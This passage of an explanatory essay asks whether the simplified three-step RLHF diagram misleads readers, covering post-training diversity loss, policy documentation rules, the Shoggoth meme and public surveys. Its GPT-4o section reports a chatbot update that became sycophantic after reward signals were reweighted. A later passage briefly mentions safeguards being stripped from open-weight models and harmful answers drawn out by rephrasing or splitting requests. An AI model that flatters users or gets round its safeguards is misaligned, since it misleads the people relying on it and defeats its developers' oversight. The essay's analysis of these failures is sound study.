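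*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) is the most informative of these studies for the diagram. It follows three versions of Ai2's Olmo 3 through supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning. All three went through these stages in the same order but were trained on different data. Output diversity fell most during supervised fine-tuning when the supervised examples came from only two "teacher" models, and during direct preference optimization when they came from a wider range of sources.

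The final stage, reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, reversed a modest part of the narrowing from direct preference optimization. Someone reasoning from the bare diagram would have expected further narrowing. Adding the KL penalty to the diagram would not correct this expectation, because the reader would also need to know about the data in the earlier stages, which the diagrams omit.

The same study distinguishes harmless from harmful narrowing. On some tasks, nearly all the lost variety was wrong answers, while on others, the correct answers became more alike. Narrowing is harmless when a model stops giving five different values for 17 × 24, but harmful when it always writes the same kind of poem.

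On this evidence, the belief that RLHF reduces variety is too simple but not plainly false, so it doesn't clearly meet even the first condition for a distortion. It is often true of the whole process that people call RLHF. The narrower belief that any loss of variety comes from the reinforcement learning step is false. That belief could easily come from the diagram, or from the long history of mode collapse in other kinds of reinforcement learning, which the commenter on the 2023 post cited.

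Mode collapse is still associated with RLHF, even after janus's correction. The essay *Generative AI mode collapse*, on Gwern Branwen's website, introduces the problem as a side effect of "preference-learning approaches like RLHF", though it also names instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. Users soon found the model too flattering. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong and changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

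OpenAI's short first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The software developer Simon Willison called this account "relatively thin". When OpenAI published a longer one on May 2, Willison (2025) compared it to a good report on a service outage.

The longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes training that differs from the three-step diagram in several ways. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, each involving new post-training. For each update, OpenAI often tests many small changes separately, then combines them into one model. Post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning on ideal responses written by people or existing models. Reinforcement learning follows,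 using a combination of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer.

The April update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included fresher data and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT use information from earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

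A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest correction one point above a flattering answer, while user ratings put the flattering answer two points ahead. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the correction leads by 0.4 points. If the primary signal's weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points, so training favors flattery even though neither signal's scores have changed.

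OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before release. Its automatic tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o before but had no test for it in the release process. It gave the positive results more weight than the testers' doubts and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

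### Common explanations of the flattery

Other explanations vary in how much of this they include. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* reported both of OpenAI's explanations, including the weakened primary signal. The education company DeepLearning.AI's news item *The User Is Always… a Genius!* attributed the behavior to overtraining on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but also covered the testers' doubts and the lapses in quality control.

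*SRC02 — Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2026), a self-published assessment of OpenAI's first statement as a source, gives a cruder explanation, calling the incident "RLHF-induced sycophancy at scale". It warns that OpenAI has an incentive to present a fundamental limitation of RLHF as a fixable bug. The warning is reasonable, since OpenAI's account is the only inside evidence and OpenAI did not publish separate tests of each change. OpenAI also calls its findings an early assessment.

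The rollback is evidence against the idea that RLHF makes this degree of flattery inevitable. The version OpenAI restored was more balanced, and OpenAI says it generally uses reinforcement learning in post-training its models. The structural explanation still has some merit, because if the primary signal had to hold sycophancy in check, some other part of the training was presumably pushing toward it.

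The table compares OpenAI's account with what the three-step diagram could show.

| Part of OpenAI's account | Could the three-step diagram show it? |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on ideal responses | Yes, although its examples come only from labelers |
| A reward that favors agreeable answers | Yes, if labelers rank those answers highly |
| Several reward signals with different weights | No, it has one reward model |
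| Ratings from ordinary users | No, only labelers give feedback |
| Five major updates in about a year | No, but a return arrow would suggest repeated training |
| Small changes tested separately, then combined | No |
| Memory of earlier conversations | No |
| A missing sycophancy test and the decision to release | No, since these belong to the review after training |

Adding the four usual omissions to the diagram would make little difference in this case. Only repeated training has a clear place in OpenAI's account, which does not mention a KL penalty or pretraining-data mixing. The theory of sycophancy suggests that a KL penalty would limit a shift toward flattery but would not reverse the reward that caused it. The diagram's most important gap here is that it shows the reward model as a single box, which readers are unlikely to notice as an omission.

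The belief that RLHF caused the flattery is roughly true, so it is not a distortion. OpenAI itself traces the problem largely to rewards based on human reactions. A more specific belief, that the update was sycophantic because paid labelers had preferred flattering answers, fits the diagram well, but nothing in OpenAI's account supports it. None of these explanations includes that claim. They mention users' ratings, as OpenAI's first statement did, so their writers seem to have relied on the company's words instead of a diagram of InstructGPT.

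### What critics of RLHF included

The best-known critique of RLHF covers two features that the simplified diagram leaves out, repeated rounds of feedback and a limit on reward maximization. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) divide RLHF into collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimizing the policy, and explain that developers in practice repeat these steps or carry them out at the same time. Their formula for optimizing the policy adds a regularizer, a term that restrains the training, such as a penalty on divergence between two sets of probabilities. If the diagram had misled researchers in general, their criticisms should have overlooked these features.

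Many of their objections would still apply however the diagram was improved. For instance, they argue that people cannot reliably judge answers to difficult questions, and that a single reward function cannot represent a society whose members disagree. A KL penalty would not help a labeler find a subtle error in a legal argument. Repeated rounds would produce more judgments, but a labeler who missed the error once could easily miss it again.

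Mode collapse is a partial exception. Casper and colleagues list it among the problems with reinforcement learning and cite GPT-4's loss of calibration. Later studies that separate the stages of training provide evidence that other stages contribute too, so this part of the critique reflects the evidence available in 2023 rather than ignorance of the penalty.

Two other reviews include parts that the diagram omits. *RLHF Deciphered* describes adding the pretraining objective to RLHF as a way to substantially reduce the alignment tax. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) focuses on methods that learn the reward function online, from feedback that keeps arriving during training. It also criticizes reward models for tending to learn what correlates with people's feedback instead of what causes it, a problem that can arise with or without the penalty.

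These works count against the claim that the diagram misled the researchers who study RLHF most closely. Korbak, who wrote the 2023 critique with 31 others, had published the Bayesian interpretation of the KL penalty a year earlier and was unlikely to overlook the penalty. The works provide less evidence about everyone else. Researchers who mainly use finished chatbots have less reason to read the formula, and a review by specialists cannot show what those researchers believe.

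## How policy documents, the press and the public describe the training

Specialists can read the formula in the InstructGPT paper, but officials, journalists and chatbot users mostly rely on much shorter descriptions. These leave out the KL penalty and often parts of the three-step diagram, such as the reward model.

### An official report for governments

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts worked on, aims to give policymakers a shared scientific account of general-purpose AI. Its background chapter divides development into six stages: data collection and curation, pretraining, post-training, system integration, deployment, and monitoring and updates after release.

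The report gives RLHF one sentence, in its description of the third stage. It defines RLHF as rewarding outputs that match human preferences and penalizing those that don't, based on human feedback. This definition omits the reward model, so a reader could easily suppose that people reward or penalize every answer during training. The InstructGPT diagram would correct that mistake, because its third column shows the reward model calculating the reward.

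The same chapter describes repetition better than the diagram does. It says that the stages often "overlap in an iterative manner" and that developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until a model meets their specifications. This shows that training isn't a single pass, but it doesn't quite describe the repeated rounds at Anthropic and Meta, because a developer can repeatedly train and test a model without collecting new judgments of the latest version's answers.

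The report places data filtering in the first stage, before pretraining, where teams remove harmful text and duplicates from material gathered across the internet. Its description of post-training doesn't cover the selection of prompts, comparisons or labelers, or mention the KL penalty or pretraining-data mixing.

These gaps have not led to a mistaken recommendation, because the report makes no specific policy recommendations, as Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes in *International AI safety report 2026* (2025). The report does note that rules on access to computing power matter most for pretraining, while labor costs and rules on cross-border contracts matter for data labeling. A developer who collects new comparisons every week, as Anthropic did in 2022, needs labelers throughout the project, but someone who pictures a single batch might expect a rise in labor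 costs to matter only once. There is no sign that a government has acted on the simpler picture.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also wrongly describes DeepSeek-V3 as a smaller "student" of DeepSeek-R1, an error unrelated to the four missing parts. V3 did learn from the outputs of an R1 model, but the two are the same size, and DeepSeek built R1 from V3's base model. Models that help train each other are hard to fit into any list of training stages.

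The introduction to the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) lists data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in the training data, among the reasons that AI needs its own security code. The InstructGPT figure would give a security officer some help, because it shows labelers writing answers and ranking outputs, and an attacker could corrupt both kinds of data. But the officer would need a fuller picture, because the figure does not show the web text used in pretraining or any filtering that might catch poisoned examples.

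### What EU rules require developers to document

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training. Under the relevant annex, reproduced by the German data protection firm DATUREX, they must describe their training methods, their key design choices and the reasons for them, and what the model is "designed to optimise for". They must also explain how they obtained, selected and curated (for example, filtered) their data.

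The transparency chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, written by a group that Oliver and Bommasani (2025) led, turns these duties into a *Model Documentation Form*. Developers can sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the act. In the form's box for the training process, they give a general description of the "main steps or stages" in about 400 words.

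The sample answer in the box describes a model trained in two steps. The model first learns to predict the next word on a large body of text, going through the data once. It is then "post-trained on a dataset of human preferences for 10 epochs" to align it with human values and make it more useful.

The sample answer contains none of the four parts. It shows less than the InstructGPT figure because it also leaves out supervised fine-tuning and the reward model. The "10 epochs" are ten passes through the same data, each using the same judgments, though they may look like repeated rounds.

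The sample answer is not binding, and the rest of the instructions require more. For InstructGPT, a full account of what the model was designed to optimize for would include the reward, the KL penalty and the pretraining term. The instructions also mention "the relevance of different parameters", which could cover β and γ. But OpenAI's summaries in 2022 described the last step as maximizing the reward, and another developer could write the same in good faith. Regulators might then learn about the penalty only by asking a further question.

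Repeated rounds of training are the easiest part to miss. Meta could accurately list supervised fine-tuning, reward modeling, rejection sampling and PPO as the main steps for Llama 2 without mentioning that the chat model went through five versions. Rounds after release are harder to miss, because signatories must update the documentation for new versions of a model and keep the old documentation for 10 years. These terms would create a record of a series of updates like those OpenAI made to GPT-4o, but possibly not of the same number of rounds before release.

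The *Model Documentation Form* gives filtering more space than the whole training process. Four boxes cover how the developer obtained, selected and annotated the data, how it cleaned the data, how it looked for unsuitable sources, and how it looked for biases. Their recommended lengths total 1,200 words, three times the allowance for the training process. Although diagrams omit filtering, the drafters clearly did not overlook it.

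Even so, the examples of cleaning, such as removing advertisements, fit pretraining text better than they fit human comparisons. The box also covers turning acquired data into training data, which suggests work that finishes before training starts. But Xiaomi's developers discard uninformative groups of answers while reinforcement learning is running. A developer with a similar filter might not think to describe it in either place.

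The Open Data Institute, a British nonprofit, welcomed the added detail on data selection and annotation in the final version of the code, but asked for more about the people who do the work. Its proposals include naming the organizations that help curate and annotate datasets. This would be useful for preference-based fine-tuning, where a small group of labelers (about 40 for InstructGPT) can have a large influence.

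### Who sees the answers

Companies that build products on a model are entitled to the description of data cleaning but not the description of the training process. Only the AI Office, which supervises these models for the EU, and national authorities can get the latter. National authorities must go through the AI Office, state a legal basis and request only what they strictly need. Oliver and Bommasani encourage developers to consider publishing some of the information, but developers don't have to.

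The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta, DeepSeek and Xiaomi have published some of the most detailed recipes but are not on the list. They can show that they comply with the act in other ways. The form could therefore give regulators information about the closed recipes that outsiders know least about, while outsiders learn nothing new.

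The public gets a separate document that summarizes the training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what it must contain. Developers must cover every stage from pretraining to alignment and state whether they used data from users' conversations, data generated by other models, or data labeled by people they commissioned.

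Developers don't have to give the exact mix of data sources. They must describe how they respected copyright holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content, but the section covering these steps expressly excludes data selection meant to make the model more capable. A developer could report that it used human comparisons without revealing that it discarded most of them. Pretraining-data mixing would also be hidden, because an entry for a web dataset doesn't show whether the developer reused the same text during reinforcement learning.

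The Commission says it drew the line there to keep confidential "the precise manner in which providers curate the data and train their models". The template followed a consultation with more than 430 responses, and the Commission took comments from 111 stakeholders into account in the final version. Trade secrets are enough to explain the omissions, and there is no evidence that a diagram influenced them.

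The table shows how the four parts fare in these texts.

| Text | KL penalty | Pretraining-data mixing | Repeated rounds | Data filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, section on how developers build models | No | No | Partly, as alternating training and testing | Yes, before pretraining |
| *Model Documentation Form*, sample answer | No | No | No | No |
| *Model Documentation Form*, instructions | Only if the developer includes it in what the model optimizes for | Only if the developer includes it in what the model optimizes for | Only if the developer considers it a main step or key choice | Yes |
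| European Commission, public summary | No | No | No, though further training can require an update | Only for copyright opt-outs and illegal content |

No duty in these texts depends on a false belief about any of the four parts. But a developer could truthfully answer the question about "main steps" and still leave a regulator believing that training was a single pass.

### The monster with a smiley face

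When the German news site heise online covered the report in *AI Safety Report 2026*, it described post-training as refining models for specific tasks after their "actual training". The report had called post-training the second stage of training. Heise online added the word "actual", perhaps in translation. The word fits a common belief that pretraining is the real training and everything afterward is a finishing touch.

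The Shoggoth meme, which spread on Twitter, illustrates this belief. It shows a language model that has only been pretrained as a shoggoth, a huge, shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, and RLHF as a small smiley-face mask that makes the monster look friendly.

One 2023 explainer places the meme beneath a diagram of ChatGPT's development and jokes that the two look much the same if you squint. In its account, pretraining on unselected web text produces the monster, supervised fine-tuning makes it more or less presentable, and RLHF adds the smile for customers. The explainer's diagram shows pretraining as the first phase and combines the reward model and reinforcement learning in the last. The InstructGPT figure starts with an already pretrained GPT-3, so it leaves out the stage that produces the monster. The explainer's text covers both the KL penalty and the pretraining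 term, so its author knew about them when making the comparison.

The meme adds several ideas that are in neither diagram. It shows pretraining as an enormous body and fine-tuning as a tiny mask, which gives the stages relative sizes. It implies that the pretrained model has a hidden character that survives fine-tuning unchanged. It also makes the friendly behavior look like a separate object that could fall off, whereas fine-tuning changes the weights that pretraining produced.

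The parts missing from the InstructGPT figure do not explain these ideas. A KL penalty holds the policy near the SFT model, and mixing in pretraining data pulls it back toward GPT-3. Adding them to the figure would make the mask look thinner. Someone who took the figure as complete should expect reinforcement learning to move the policy as far as necessary to get the highest score, which is the opposite of the meme. The belief in a thin mask therefore fails the second condition for a distortion, because it would be false even if the figure showed the whole training procedure.

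### How thin the layer is

Whether the meme is right depends on what "thin" means. Preference training can take little compute and still have a large effect, and that effect can be easy to undo.

The best argument for the meme is that fine-tuning takes so few resources. InstructGPT's fine-tuning used only a tiny fraction of what its pretraining did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3 cost about $10,000, and cites researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. If 1,000 examples are enough, the models probably had most of the ability before fine-tuning.

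These figures exclude the cost of training the teacher model that produced the examples. Reinforcement learning can also cost much more; Xiaomi's run for *MiMo-V2.6* cost $2.6 million.

That run also made the model much better at software engineering, which is hard to describe as a change of expression. The *International AI Safety Report* finds that, across the field, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when a model is in use, whereas earlier ones came mostly from bigger models and more pretraining. The thin layer was already out of date as a description of all post-training by early 2026.

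However, most of this evidence is about RLVR, in which a checker supplies the reward. The meme is about training on human preferences, and the belief is better supported for that kind of training. The KL penalty was designed to keep the changes small, and InstructGPT answered questions largely with knowledge that GPT-3 already had. But even preference training can change more than tone. PPO made the largest GPT-3 model far more truthful about common misconceptions, and the GPT-4o update showed that new feedback can quickly change a chatbot's character.

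There is also good evidence that some effects of fine-tuning are easy to undo. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that safeguards are easier to remove from models whose weights anyone can download, and that users can sometimes get harmful answers from other models by rephrasing a request or splitting it into steps. This supports the idea that the mask can slip, but not that there is a monster with aims of its own underneath. GPT-3's response to the moon-landing prompt, for example, was odd but not sinister.

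### What the public thinks chatbots do

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 US adults and weighted the sample to represent the country. The margin of error was 3.2 percentage points. About 30% of respondents used chatbots at least sometimes, and 42% had never used one.

The pollsters' analysis focused on attitudes toward AI, but they published the full dataset. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), an essay by an education researcher, uses it to examine what people understood.

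| Question | Accurate answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| What do chatbots mainly do? | Write and answer questions with text: 86% | Play video games: 5%. Control robots: 5%. Manage spreadsheets: 4% |
| How do AI systems learn to write? | They read huge amounts of text: 39% | Programmers wrote rules for writing: 33%. People typed in answers to millions of questions: 23% |
| What is AI doing when it answers a question? | Guessing the next words from learned patterns: 28% | Looking up the exact answer in a database: 45%. Following a prewritten script: 21%. A person writes each answer: 6% |
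| What does it mean that AI can "hallucinate"? | It makes things up: 51% | It creates images in its mind: 21%. Too many questions overwhelm it: 18% |

On the third question, nearly half of people chose the database, so they were not simply guessing. The share who answered correctly, 28%, was within the margin of error of the 25% expected from random guessing. The percentages for the four answers add up to 100%, so people apparently had no way to say they didn't know.

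A language model does not produce text by looking things up, and the essay warns that people who believe it does may trust invented answers too much. The belief is understandable in someone who has watched a chatbot search the web, as many chatbots can.

The second question is more relevant to diagrams. The InstructGPT figure would help to correct the belief that programmers wrote the rules, since it shows a model learning from examples and rankings. But the belief that people typed in the answers resembles the figure's first column, where a labeler writes the desired answer to a prompt. Someone who knew only that figure could easily choose this option, since the figure has no step in which a model reads large amounts of text.

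Here a diagram would be misleading people by omission, but the missing part would be pretraining, which is not one of the four. This is also only a possibility, because the results don't show where people got their ideas, and few of them are likely to have seen a diagram of RLHF. Their ideas more likely came from ordinary software, which does follow written rules, and search engines, which do look things up.

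College graduates and frequent users were more likely to choose the accurate answer to this question. The youngest adults did best, while older people tended to choose the answer about programmers' rules.

Most of the public, then, has few beliefs about RLHF that omissions in the diagram could have made false. A person who thinks a chatbot copies its answers from a database probably has no opinion about whether its training included a KL penalty. Adding the penalty to a public explainer would not help that person and might make the explainer harder to follow. Showing that the model first learns to predict text would address errors that more than half of the respondents made.

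The questions reported in the essay do not cover human feedback, reward models or repeated training, so they can't show what the minority who have heard of RLHF believe about it. The three-step diagram could have misled only the students, journalists and officials who have seen it, and a national sample of this size would contain too few of them to study separately.

Asking people how well they understand the subject would be a poor substitute for testing them. In an October 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, most Americans reported a basic or working knowledge of the technology. Those who called their knowledge advanced or expert tended to hold views on regulation similar to those of people who scored low on the survey's measure of knowledge. This is a reason not to rely on their self-ratings alone, though it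 doesn't prove that they knew little.

Public understanding may have changed since these surveys. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center finding that 49% of American adults had used a chatbot by June 2026, up from 33% in 2024. But more experience may not have helped much with the database error, since 44% of regular users in the Searchlight poll chose the database, almost the same share as among all respondents.
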